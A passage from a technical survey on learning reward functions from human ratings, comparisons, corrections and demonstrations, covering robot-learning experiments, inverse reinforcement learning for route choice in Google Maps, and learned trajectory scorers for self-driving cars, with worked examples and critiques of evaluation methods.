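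In a test of the method, eight people each gave 100 ratings for a simulated reaching arm, a hopping figure or both. Participants chose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, perhaps because they were inconsistent or because they cared about things that the true reward ignores. Policies still learned faster and performed better than with the earlier method from *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, and performed only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. Participants rated their overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

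Starting from a rough reward can also reduce the number of answers needed. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) adds a learned correction to a prior reward, which can be as simple as a penalty for the distance between a robot's hand and an object. The correction also takes the prior's value as an input, so the learner can reverse a bad prior. In one test, a program could not learn a task from a prior with its sign flipped, but it reached 100% success when the correction was added.

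They then asked five volunteers for comparisons on a window-opening task, with a budget of 400 instead of the 5,000 in their standard simulated tests. The hand-to-object prior led to faster learning and more success than PEBBLE, a popular comparison-based method that starts without a prior. A prior also reduces the harm from wrong answers. When 10% of simulated answers on a button-pressing task were wrong, a method without a prior succeeded 16.0% of the time, compared with 98.8% for a method with a hand-written prior. With 15% wrong, the success rates fell to 2.3% and 46.0%.

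People can also explain their choices. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road drives, each tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Their reward model learns to predict both the choice and the tags. When they added its output to a hand-written reward, the share of drives that reached the goal without a collision rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. They report 30 drives per method, so a gap of this size could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the tags from that of the rest of the human reward.

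### Designing a reward from a written description

In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, trials take substantial resources and nobody has a formula for good sportsmanship. Sony's racing agent GT Sophy, which has beaten top human players, learned from a reward that experts refined by hand. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to replace that work with a single instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

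A language model, GPT-4o, turned the instruction into ten reward functions written as code. The system kept five and trained an agent on each. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared every pair of agents using video and driving data, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned its choices into a ranking. One of the researchers watched the top agent and described its faults, and GPT-4o used the comments to write ten more rewards. After four rounds, the system trained a final agent on the best reward for much longer. A run of that length takes about ten days for GT Sophy.

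The team had no true reward to score against, so they scored each agent by its finishing place in races against 19 built-in opponents. They counted an agent as finishing last if it spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They ran each version of the system ten times.

| Version | Final agents within the limits | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
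|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments clearly mattered, but both models are now well behind the best available, so the gap may have narrowed. GPT-4.1 was already a reasonable judge, agreeing with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while those people agreed with one another 79% of the time. Its agreement fell to 63% when it had only video.

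The system chose five rewards out of ten by dropping those that disagreed most with earlier preferences. Ma and colleagues found that this filter did clearly better than chance only after about 100 preferences. Each run collected at most 40, so the filter probably added little.

### A checklist for reading a result

- Find out who gave the feedback. It may come from a program, the researchers or outsiders, and outsiders may still be specialists. Of the 16 participants in Muslimani and Taylor's own experiment, 12 had a background in AI or machine learning. In the 2017 work, an author answered for two of the eight robotics tasks, and the authors supplied all the feedback for the backflips.
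- Check how much feedback there was, and in what unit. In their simulated tests, Kharyal and colleagues counted one rating and one comparison as equal, but a comparison means watching two clips. The number of runs matters too. Christiano and colleagues averaged three or five runs for each simulated result but had only one run behind each human result.
- Look for ways in which the true reward could have leaked into the labels or the training. The table lists some examples.

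| Where the leak can occur | Example |
|---|---|
| The simulator's rules | If an attempt ends when the robot falls, the ending itself carries information about the task. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings for this reason. |
| The screen | Cao and colleagues displayed each clip's total reward above it while volunteers chose. |
| The instructions | Muslimani and Taylor advised participants on a pole-balancing task to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher. |
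| Preparation | Participants in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* learned the true reward first. |
| The choice of clips | In their tests on fixed sets of clips, Kharyal and colleagues used recordings of an agent that was training on the true reward. |

A leak doesn't always invalidate a result. Teaching people the reward is reasonable when the aim is to study how they answer. The on-screen totals should have helped both methods trained on the volunteers' answers, so the comparison between them may still be fair. But the experiment can't show how well a method would learn from 400 comparisons made by people who judged from the clips alone.

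## Learning route preferences from the trips people take

Route choice probably meets the requirements of IRL better than any other setting outside simulation. A digital map lists every road and permitted turn, so the learner knows which options a driver had. A given turn always leads onto the same road, so chance barely affects the outcome of a choice. Every trip has a destination, and phones and taxis can record huge numbers of trips. Researchers have no true reward for comparison, so they mostly test a learned reward on trips kept out of the training data.

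### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the records to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. They then discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy.

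They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They assumed that drivers weigh these features the same way wherever they are going, so every trip could help estimate one set of weights. After fitting the maximum-entropy model to 20% of the trips, they used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

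| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, judged by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier IRL method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule applied to one turn at a time | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The learned weights can also be interpreted in seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. On this scale, each extra road segment adds a penalty of 1.4 seconds to the time for its length, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

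### From one city to the world

Google later applied the same idea to the world's roads. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) used anonymised trips that Google Maps recorded over two weeks while people were using navigation. They removed trips that had loops or poor GPS data, or that were unusually long. This left 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, split by date. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments.

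Each of the 200 million road segments is a state, and each turn is an action. A forbidden turn has a reward of minus infinity. All other rewards are zero or negative, because a positive reward could make driving in circles worthwhile.

The maximum-entropy model needs rewards far enough below zero to keep Z, the sum of the exponential weights of all possible routes, finite. If every junction offered two ways on, the number of possible routes would double with each step. The reward for each step would then have to be below −ln 2, or about −0.69, for the weights of longer routes to shrink faster than their number grows. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the training loss when rewards came close to zero.

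Training started from Google's existing route scores, which added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to predicted travel times. The largest reward model added an adjustment that a small neural network computed from a road's features, such as its surface and speed limit. It also added an individual number for every connection on the map, which brought the total to 360 million parameters. The team trained a separate model for each region of the world.

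### One update, worked by hand

Their fitting algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), assumes that a driver chooses by the Boltzmann rule for the next H steps and follows the best path after that.

Suppose a driver can get from home to work by a bypass that costs 6. The driver can also take a main road that costs 2 to a square, then either North Street, which costs 3, or South Street, which costs 4. Each road's reward is its cost with a minus sign. The route by North Street is cheapest, with a total cost of 5, but the recorded driver took the bypass. With H = 1, the program updates the rewards as follows.

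1. It runs a shortest-path search to find the best way to work from every point. From the square this is North Street, at −3.
2. It scores the choices at home. The bypass scores −6 and the main road scores −2 − 3 = −5. With β = 1, the probability of the bypass is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, and that of the main road is 0.73.
3. It assumes that a driver on the main road continues by the best path, so the predicted use of North Street is also 0.73.
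4. It subtracts predicted use from actual use. The bypass gets 1 − 0.27 = +0.73, and the main road and North Street each get −0.73.
5. It changes each reward by this difference times a step size. With a step size of 0.5, the bypass now costs 5.63 and the North Street route costs 5.73, so the driver's choice has become the best one.

On a longer trip, the program makes these predictions from every segment the driver passed through. Training makes small updates over many trips, and opposite choices by different drivers move the rewards in opposite directions. When a neural network computes the rewards, an update also changes the rewards of other roads with similar features.

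Changing H changes which roads take the blame for a wrong prediction:

| Road | H = 0 | H = 1 | H = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | +1 | +0.73 | +0.79 |
| Main road | −1 | −0.73 | −0.79 |
| North Street | −1 | −0.73 | −0.58 |
| South Street | 0 | 0 | −0.21 |

At H = 0, RHIP only compares the driver's route with the best one. This is maximum margin planning, apart from a margin term that can be included in the reward. At H = 1, RHIP becomes Bayesian IRL, which scores each turn by the best route that could follow it. With an infinite H, it becomes maximum-entropy IRL. In this example, H = 2 gives the same result as an infinite H, because no route has more than two choices. The square's value is then ln(e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or about −2.69, instead of −3, because South Street also counts as a possible way onward.

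Ziebart and colleagues objected to scoring one turn at a time. If all three routes were equally good, the maximum-entropy model would give each a probability of one third. The H = 1 rule would give the bypass one half and the other two a quarter each, only because those two share their first road.

In Google's tests, a horizon of H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all the options within some horizon and only approximate beyond it, but the accuracy gain is too small to be much evidence for this.

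### Where the improvement came from

The main measure was the share of validation trips on which the highest-reward route exactly matched the one the driver took. Google had no worldwide data for two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, so it tested them only in its experimental group of nine metropolitan areas.

| Test | Fastest route | Hand-tuned costs | Best other IRL method | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
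| Driving, worldwide | 38.9% | 42.8% | not tested | 49.6% |
| Driving, metropolitan areas | 40.3% | 42.7% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| Two-wheelers, metropolitan areas | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.5% | 55.6% |

The relative gain over the hand-tuned costs is about 16% for driving worldwide and about 24% for two-wheelers. Barnes (2023) calls both gains global in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Google's announcement of the work, but the two-wheeler gain comes only from the metropolitan areas.

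RHIP's lead over the next-best IRL method was 0.23 percentage points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers. With p-values of 0.051 and 0.122, neither lead is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, although the team considers its test conservative. The choice of reward model mattered far more. In the metropolitan areas, RHIP matched 45.5% of drives with a simple weighted sum of features and 50.3% with the full model. Most of this gain seems to come from letting the program adjust the reward for individual roads, since those adjustments alone reached 49.3%.

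Part of this result may reflect memorisation. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice research, warn that when researchers split data trip by trip, the same travellers and destinations can appear in both the training and test sets. Splitting by date within two weeks doesn't prevent this, because commuters repeat their trips. The result is good evidence about the following week's trips on the same roads, but weaker evidence about a new road, for which the model has no individual adjustment.

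### One table of costs for every destination

If Google had trained a policy to predict each turn directly, the policy would have needed the destination as an input, because the right turn depends on it. A full table of turns would need an entry for every combination of position, turn and destination. With 200 million possible destinations, that table would be 200 million times as large as a table of rewards. A neural network could compress it, but Google would have to run the network at every step of every requested route.

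A reward needs only one number per connection. Google computes these numbers once, stores them, and uses a fast search to find the best route between any two points. Changing the destination only changes where the search stops.

Potential shaping, which made the coffee robot fail in a changed room, does no harm here. It changes the total reward of every route between the same two points by the same amount, so the best route stays the same. This also holds after a road closure, because a closure removes some routes without changing where the remaining turns lead.

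Many sets of road costs can produce the same route, which matters to anyone who wants to read the cost of a single road as a preference. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026) faced this problem in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, where they estimated how costly each road seems to an individual driver. Their neural network computes these perceived costs from the driver's characteristics, the trip and the traffic, and training adjusts them until the lowest-cost path matches the driver's route. To address this, they added a penalty that keeps the costs close to average travel times. The penalty gives the costs a sensible scale, but the choice between sets that fit equally well then depends on the penalty rather than on the driver's behaviour.

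### The gate in Nottingham

Learned rewards can also reflect mistakes in the map. One road in Nottingham has a gate that is almost never closed. The map wrongly listed the road as private property, so Google Maps penalised it heavily and sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers regularly used the gated road, and the reward model learned a large positive adjustment that cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable when posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative adjustment.

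Both changes improved the routes, but neither describes a preference, since drivers in Nottingham don't go through the gate because they like gates. Tran and colleagues argue that closed and prohibited roads should be removed from the planner's options, because the planner can still choose a road that has a large penalty. A learned cost can also go out of date. If the owner began locking the Nottingham gate, the planner would keep sending drivers there until someone corrected the stored costs.

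The adjustments are useful for finding such errors, though. Barnes and colleagues found their examples by looking for the largest adjustments in each region, and a mapping team could do the same and then correct the map itself.

### When the app has already given advice

The Google trips come from people who had navigation switched on, so the app had already suggested a route. Rawat and Rust (2026) say in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these trips revealed travellers' route preferences. Tran and colleagues object that a platform selected the observed routes, so the routes do not necessarily show what the population prefers.

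This problem is more serious the more often people follow the advice. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese navigation service Amap, reports that over 95% of navigation users follow the top-ranked route. Suppose an app recommends route A over route B on 100 trips, and drivers take A on 95 of them. A learner that assumes a free choice with β = 1 will estimate that A is better by ln(95/5), or about 2.9 points. But if the same drivers would have followed a recommendation of B just as readily, the learner could have produced the opposite estimate had the app recommended B. An app that trains on these trips will then favour A more strongly and collect more trips that seem to confirm that A is better.

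Drivers who ignore the advice are more informative. The Nottingham correction depended on them because the app was recommending the detour. But they may differ from other drivers, for example by knowing the area better. Anyone who collects trips for this purpose should therefore record which routes the app showed, in what order, and whether the driver chose one before setting off. Randomly varying the order of similar routes would also help separate the effect of the advice from the driver's preferences.

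Zhao and colleagues define a preference as one quantity to minimise within limits on others, rather than inferring it from trips. For example, "avoid congestion" can mean the least congested route whose time and distance are no more than 1.2 times the minimum. They use past trips to predict facts about a route, such as how long it takes. This works well for travel time, which doesn't depend on why a driver chose the route. They also predict how likely drivers are to leave a recommended route, but the data for this cover only routes that the app recommended. The method's main drawback is that a designer decides what "avoid congestion" means.

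### What a matched route shows

About half of the worldwide drives still didn't match the RHIP route exactly. Some of these misses are trivial, because a route with one different segment in a hundred counts the same as a completely different route. Researchers therefore use several measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Trips where the predicted and actual routes are identical | Treats a tiny difference as a complete miss |
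| 90% match | Trips where at least 90% of the distance agrees | Depends on an arbitrary cut-off |
| Overlap, also called coverage rate | Segments in both routes divided by segments in either | Can be high when the one choice that mattered was wrong |
| Log-likelihood | The probability that the model gave to the actual route | Requires a model that produces probabilities |
| Deviation rate | How often drivers leave a recommended route | Drivers may follow a poor route because the app recommended it |

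If two routes have 100 segments each and share 90 of them, their overlap is 90/110, or 0.82. Worldwide, average overlap rose from 0.69 with the hand-tuned costs to 0.72 with RHIP.

A model can do better on one measure and much worse on another. In the metropolitan areas, RHIP with only the individual road adjustments matched 49.3% of drives exactly, compared with 46.3% for the neural network alone. But it assigned far lower probabilities to the routes drivers took, with an average negative log-likelihood of 26.7 compared with 3.6. It is therefore the better choice for recommending a single route, but a poor one for estimating how many drivers will use a particular street.

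Perfect prediction may also be impossible. If 60% of drivers between two points take one road and 40% take another, a single recommendation can match at most 60% of them. Kim, Kang and Sohn cite studies in which only 40% to 60% of travellers took the fastest path, even allowing for congestion. Personal rewards could explain some of that variation, but not the choices of a driver who alternates between two equally good roads.

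Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the app had served the traveller well. Zhao and colleagues point out that people tend to drive familiar routes that may not be best for them. A model can therefore get a perfect score by reproducing the habit, but it gets no credit for finding a better route.

Live tests can measure what drivers do with a new recommendation. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* mentions A/B tests but gives no figures. In a one-week A/B test on Amap, the route-ranking model in *DSFNet* (2024) lowered the deviation rate by 1.61% and raised coverage by 3.82%, both relative to the previous model. *SCASRec* (2026) reports a test in a Chinese navigation app where a new model showed fewer routes, matched actual travel more closely and lowered the deviation rate. Offline tests can't show whether drivers would deviate from a new recommendation because,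 as *Towards Full Candidate Interaction* (2025) notes, deviations can only be recorded during real navigation. But if most people follow whatever is ranked first, a low deviation rate is weak evidence of satisfaction. It helps to measure travel times too, because they don't improve just because drivers follow the recommended route.

IRL for routes usually treats travel times as fixed, but an app with many users changes them for other drivers too. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with 0% to 100% of drivers following an app's routes. In heavy traffic at full adoption, the number of roads in use fell by up to 14%. Emissions fell when few drivers used an app, but in Rome most of the services raised them once adoption was high enough. Even a reward that perfectly captured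 each driver's preferences would not prevent these effects, because it scores one trip at a time.

The hardest test of a learned reward is predicting routes after roads or prices change. A city planning a toll wants to know how many drivers will avoid it, but past detours are ambiguous. Tran and colleagues list price sensitivity, a school deadline, missing information and a gap in the GPS record among the possible explanations for a recorded detour around a tolled road. They recommend fitting the model before a toll or closure, predicting what people will do afterwards without refitting, and recalculating congestion as drivers respond. Route-choice researchers have mostly run easier tests so far. In 2023, for instance, Zhao and Liang learned a reward from Shanghai taxi trips and predicted routes to destinations left out of training. Their work shows that a reward can transfer to new destinations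 in the same city, but it doesn't show that the reward would still predict routes after a new toll.

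## Learning a reward for self-driving cars

A route planner such as Google's picks among roads that a map already lists. A self-driving car has to choose its exact path and speed several times a second, and nobody can list every motion it could make. Other road users also react to it. A driver who sees the car edge out may brake to let it in or speed up to close the gap. The events that matter most are also the rarest, so a planner can match human drivers in 999 scenes out of 1,000 and still be useless if it fails in the one where a child runs into the road.

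In one common design, the learned reward only has to rank a limited set of candidate trajectories, which is the least demanding use of a learned reward. A program called a generator proposes these trajectories for the next few seconds. The car starts to follow the highest-ranked one, and the process repeats a fraction of a second later.

### Propose, check and score

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner of this kind built at the self-driving company Motional. DriveIRL works in four steps.

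1. The generator lays out 50 to 150 trajectories along the car's lane, with accelerations from a hard brake of 5 m/s² to a moderate speed-up of 1.5 m/s².
2. A safety filter removes the risky ones. It assumes that every other vehicle brakes hard, and that the car follows the trajectory for one second and then brakes firmly. If the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres, the filter drops the trajectory.
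3. A small neural network scores the rest. Its inputs include the time to a collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and the largest jerk, meaning the rate at which acceleration changes.
4. The car follows the trajectory with the highest score.

Most of these candidates accelerate or brake too much for the scene, and sometimes the filter removes every good one. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept the learned score but replaced the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. The search builds plans of up to eight seconds in half-second steps, with five possible levels of jerk at each step. It simulates the outcome of each plan and uses most of its 400 tries on branches that do well under a hand-written reward. It then passes 100 trajectories from the most-visited branches to the scorer.

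Tomov and colleagues trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert human driving. Each recorded moment becomes a multiple-choice question. The program generates candidate trajectories for that moment, removes any that would have hit another road user, and treats the one nearest to what the driver did as the correct answer. The distance measure gives more weight to the early parts of the trajectory, because the driver may later have reacted to something nobody could foresee, such as a light turning green.

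When Phan-Minh and colleagues used the driver's own trajectory as the correct answer, DriveIRL's comfort score in simulation fell from 0.84 to 0.55. They point out that a human trajectory differs in character from the generated ones, and that the car won't have one to choose when it drives itself. When they didn't remove the unsafe candidates first, the simulated collision rate rose from 0.1% to 3.6%.

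The choice model is partly unrealistic because the driver never saw the candidates. The method assumes that the candidates cover the sensible options well enough for the one closest to the driver's actual behaviour to represent the driver's choice.

### One scene, worked by hand

Suppose the scorer gives three candidates scores of 2, 1 and 0. A softmax, which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

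The program then computes a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. The ordinary loss is −ln P, where P is the probability of the correct answer. DriveIRL and TreeIRL use a focal loss, which multiplies −ln P by (1 − P)^γ. DriveIRL sets γ to 2. This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.

| Candidate | Score | Probability | Ordinary loss if correct | Focal loss if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
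| Slow down gently | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Hold speed | 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 1.99 |

If the driver braked hard rather than slowing gently, the ordinary loss is about 6 times as large and the focal loss is about 44 times as large. The focal loss therefore concentrates training on scenes that the scorer gets wrong. This suits driving data, in which most scenes are easy. The car was going straight in about 90% of DriveIRL's recorded scenarios and was stopped in 29%.

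The drawback is that the program no longer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The scores can still rank candidates well, but they are a poor measure of how strongly drivers prefer one candidate to another.

### Where the safety comes from

Recordings of expert drivers contain few or no crashes. The drivers avoided both cyclists and traffic cones, so the recordings can't show how much worse it is to hit a cyclist. Engineers therefore write the main safety rules by hand. In TreeIRL's search reward, the penalty for a collision is 10 times the square of the difference in speed, and getting within two metres of the vehicle ahead brings further penalties. TreeIRL then uses the learned score to pick the most human-like of the trajectories the search found.

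Tomov and colleagues tested seven planners on 7,051 simulated scenarios from Las Vegas, each lasting 20 seconds. Most planners collided in about 1% of the scenarios, so there was little measured difference in their safety. The differences were clearer in 134 scenarios where another vehicle cut in sharply, and on public roads in Las Vegas, where a safety driver was ready to take over.

| Planner | Collisions in sharp cut-ins | Miles driven on the road | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per uncomfortable event |
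|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL without its safety filter | 34% | 64.3 | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| DriveIRL with its safety filter | 16% | 87.9 | 6.76 | 1.05 |
| Tree search without the learned score | 31% | 115.8 | 7.68 | 1.40 |
| TreeIRL | 19% | 268.4 | 17.89 | 2.42 |

The hand-written filter roughly halved DriveIRL's collisions in the cut-ins and made takeovers much rarer, but it made the ride less comfortable. Adding the learned score to tree search improved comfort, as intended. It also cut collisions from 31% to 19%, so human-likeness and safety are partly linked, perhaps because careful drivers start braking earlier.

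The four planners drove 536 miles in total, and TreeIRL drove half of them. Safety drivers took over from TreeIRL 15 times for safety reasons, including four times at traffic lights but never because of a vehicle ahead or a cut-in. Having no takeovers for those last two reasons in 268 miles is encouraging, but it is still consistent, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as one every 90 miles. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL's road safety as close to two orders of magnitude better than DriveIRL's. That holds for takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but the difference for all safety takeovers is a factor of about 12.5.

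The planners in these tests controlled only the car's speed along the centre of its lane, and Phan-Minh and colleagues removed lane changes from DriveIRL's training data. The results are therefore evidence about following traffic and stopping, but don't show how well a learned score would work for merging or swerving around an obstacle.

### Do people want to be driven the way they drive?

An expert's driving is a reasonable model for a taxi fleet. For a privately owned car, researchers have proposed learning the driving style from the owner, which assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive.

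In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode through parts of it as passengers while the car drove in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

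On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of their preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. The correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style was only 0.40.

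The study was small, most participants were under 25, and the simulator didn't move, which makes speed harder to feel. The main statistical test also treated each person's answers on different tasks as if they came from different people, so the result looks more certain than it is. On one of the four tasks, participants on average preferred a more aggressive driving style than their own.

Later studies have had mixed results. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that Nojoumian and Craig found no significant difference between how aggressively people drive and how aggressively they want a self-driving car to drive. This may not contradict Basu and colleagues, whose participants also wanted a car that drove as they believed they did. In another simulator study, *Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles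 for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues note that the preferred style depends on the situation and on how much the person trusts the car. A style learned during someone's first week with a car may therefore be too cautious a year later.

Developers who want to personalise a self-driving car should at least collect some judgements from people riding as passengers. A person's own driving may not show how they want the car to drive, because people may accept risks at the wheel that they dislike as passengers.

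### Ratings for rare events

Judgements also help with events that drivers rarely meet, such as a scooter falling in front of the car. An expert can watch a recording of the event and rate several possible responses, whereas nobody can ask a driver to demonstrate a good one.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset built for this purpose. Its 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, show situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Software searched Waymo's driving logs for such situations, and people then checked the results, typically keeping about 30%. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the software kept 6,888.

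In each labelled scene, the experts mark the moment when a driving decision becomes necessary. A prediction model proposes up to 64 trajectories from that point, and software reduces them to about a dozen varied ones. The experts then choose three to rate, at least one of which must be a good response. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. The experts can deduct more when several faults combine. The best trajectory in each scene scored at least 6.

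A planner will rarely propose exactly one of the three rated trajectories, so Xu and colleagues created the Rater Feedback Score to give credit for coming close. It checks where the planned car would be after 3 seconds and again after 5. For each rated trajectory, the score at that moment is

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the expert rating. To get d, the program divides the plan's sideways distance from the rated trajectory by the allowed sideways distance, does the same for distance along the road, and takes the larger ratio. A plan within both limits gets the full rating, and the score drops quickly if the plan exceeds either limit.

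| Time | Allowed distance sideways | Allowed distance along the road |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

These limits apply at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or more. They shrink at lower speeds, to half these values below 1.4 m/s.

Suppose that after 3 seconds, a fast-moving car's plan is 1.2 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 9. Then d is 1.2 and the score is 9 × 0.1^0.2, or about 5.7. If the plan is also within the limits of a trajectory rated 6, it scores 6 against that trajectory, and the program keeps the higher score. After 5 seconds the plan is within the limits of the trajectory rated 9, so it scores 9. The final score is the average, 7.5. This average combines scores from two different trajectories, although no expert rated a plan that matches one at 3 seconds and the other at 5.

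If the average is below 4, the program raises it to 4. A plan that copies a trajectory rated 2 therefore scores 4, and so does a sensible plan unlike anything the experts rated. Because scores actually run from 4 to 10, a score of 8 is less impressive than it sounds.

The best published score on the hidden test set is 8.135, reported by Seo and Joa (2026) in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*. Their driving model writes out its reasoning before it plans, and they trained a small controller that sets how strongly the reasoning influences the plan. The previous best was DriveMA-4B's 8.079. The difference of 0.056 is tiny compared with the one point that an expert deducts for unnecessary braking.

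Xu and colleagues checked the score by improving a model in ways that should help in rare scenes, such as giving it more cameras. The model's score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show that cars with higher scores crash less. They also found that the score was only loosely related to the usual measure, the average distance between the planned path and the one the recorded driver took. For example, WayNet was among the best models on distance but had a lower rater score than most.

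### Training on the ratings

Developers can also use the Rater Feedback Score as a reward. Poutine, a driving model trained this way, scored 7.986 on the test set. AutoVLA, whose developers based the reward on distance to the recorded trajectory, scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the choice of reward, but the two models also had different training data. Using the same formula for training and testing makes over-optimisation hard to notice, because a plan that exploits a weakness in the formula will also score well on the test.

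The formula can score plans only in scenes that experts have rated, and Waymo has released ratings for only the 479 scenes in its validation set. A reward model trained to predict how good a plan is could score plans in any scene. IRL-VLA trains its driving policy with a learned reward model. It scores 7.89 in Seo and Joa's list of the best published results, slightly below Poutine, but the systems differ in too many ways for this to show which kind of reward is better.

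### Corrections with a reason attached

Drivers of partly automated cars also give feedback when they grab the wheel. These corrections come when the car is doing something wrong, but they are ambiguous. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone may also bring the car closer to a puddle, and the steering alone doesn't show which of the two the driver cared about.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use what the driver says to resolve this. The reward is a weighted sum of up to six features, such as distance from cones and distance from puddles. When the driver steers and speaks, a language model picks out the features that the words refer to, suggests a change in their weights and states its confidence. The program then updates each weight:

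new weight = old weight + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ · σ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the correction changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight the language model outputs. σ² is large when the language model's estimate is uncertain. Λ measures how strongly the program holds the weight to its old value, and it is small for features the driver mentioned and large for the others.

Suppose the driver steers one unit farther from a cone and one unit closer to a puddle. With steering alone and Λ = 1, the program would raise the weight on distance from cones by 1 and lower the weight on distance from puddles by 1, as if the driver now minded puddles less. If the driver also says "stay away from the cones", the language model might suggest raising the cone weight by 2, with σ² = 0.25. The cone weight then rises by (0.25 + 2)/1.25, or 1.8. The puddle weight, with Λ = 100, σ² = 10 and no suggested change,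 falls by only 10/1001, or about 0.01.

In a simulated scene with a cone and a puddle, this method reduced the error in the learned weights from 0.59 with corrections alone to 0.08. Language without the steering term did about as well in simulation, but less well in a study where 15 non-experts used a real steering wheel to correct a simulated car. They said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. Using both signals produced significantly more accurate weights than using either alone, and participants ranked the combined method highest, though they didn't find it significantly easier to use than corrections alone.

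Participants taught a driving style that the researchers had just shown them, so the study doesn't test how well people can convey their own preferences. Processing each intervention also took roughly 3 to 6 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 40 to 80 metres in that time, so what it learned from an intervention at one cone could only help with the next. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to bring the delay below a second.

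### How each kind of test distorts the result

The Rater Feedback Score is an open-loop test, meaning it scores a plan without the car carrying it out. Such tests take few resources to run and can use real camera images, but they miss errors that build up as the car drives. A car that drifts slightly in each plan may soon be somewhere its training data never covered.

In closed-loop simulation, the car acts on its plan, the scene updates and the car plans again. The results can conflict with those of open-loop tests. When Seo and Joa removed the written reasoning from their driving model, its plans in open-loop tests came 3.3% closer to the recorded drives, by their measure of distance. But in closed-loop simulation, the model passed 243 of 300 scenes, down from 252, and had 21 at-fault collisions, up from 13. They ran each scene once, so these differences could be chance, but the open-loop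 advantage clearly didn't carry over.

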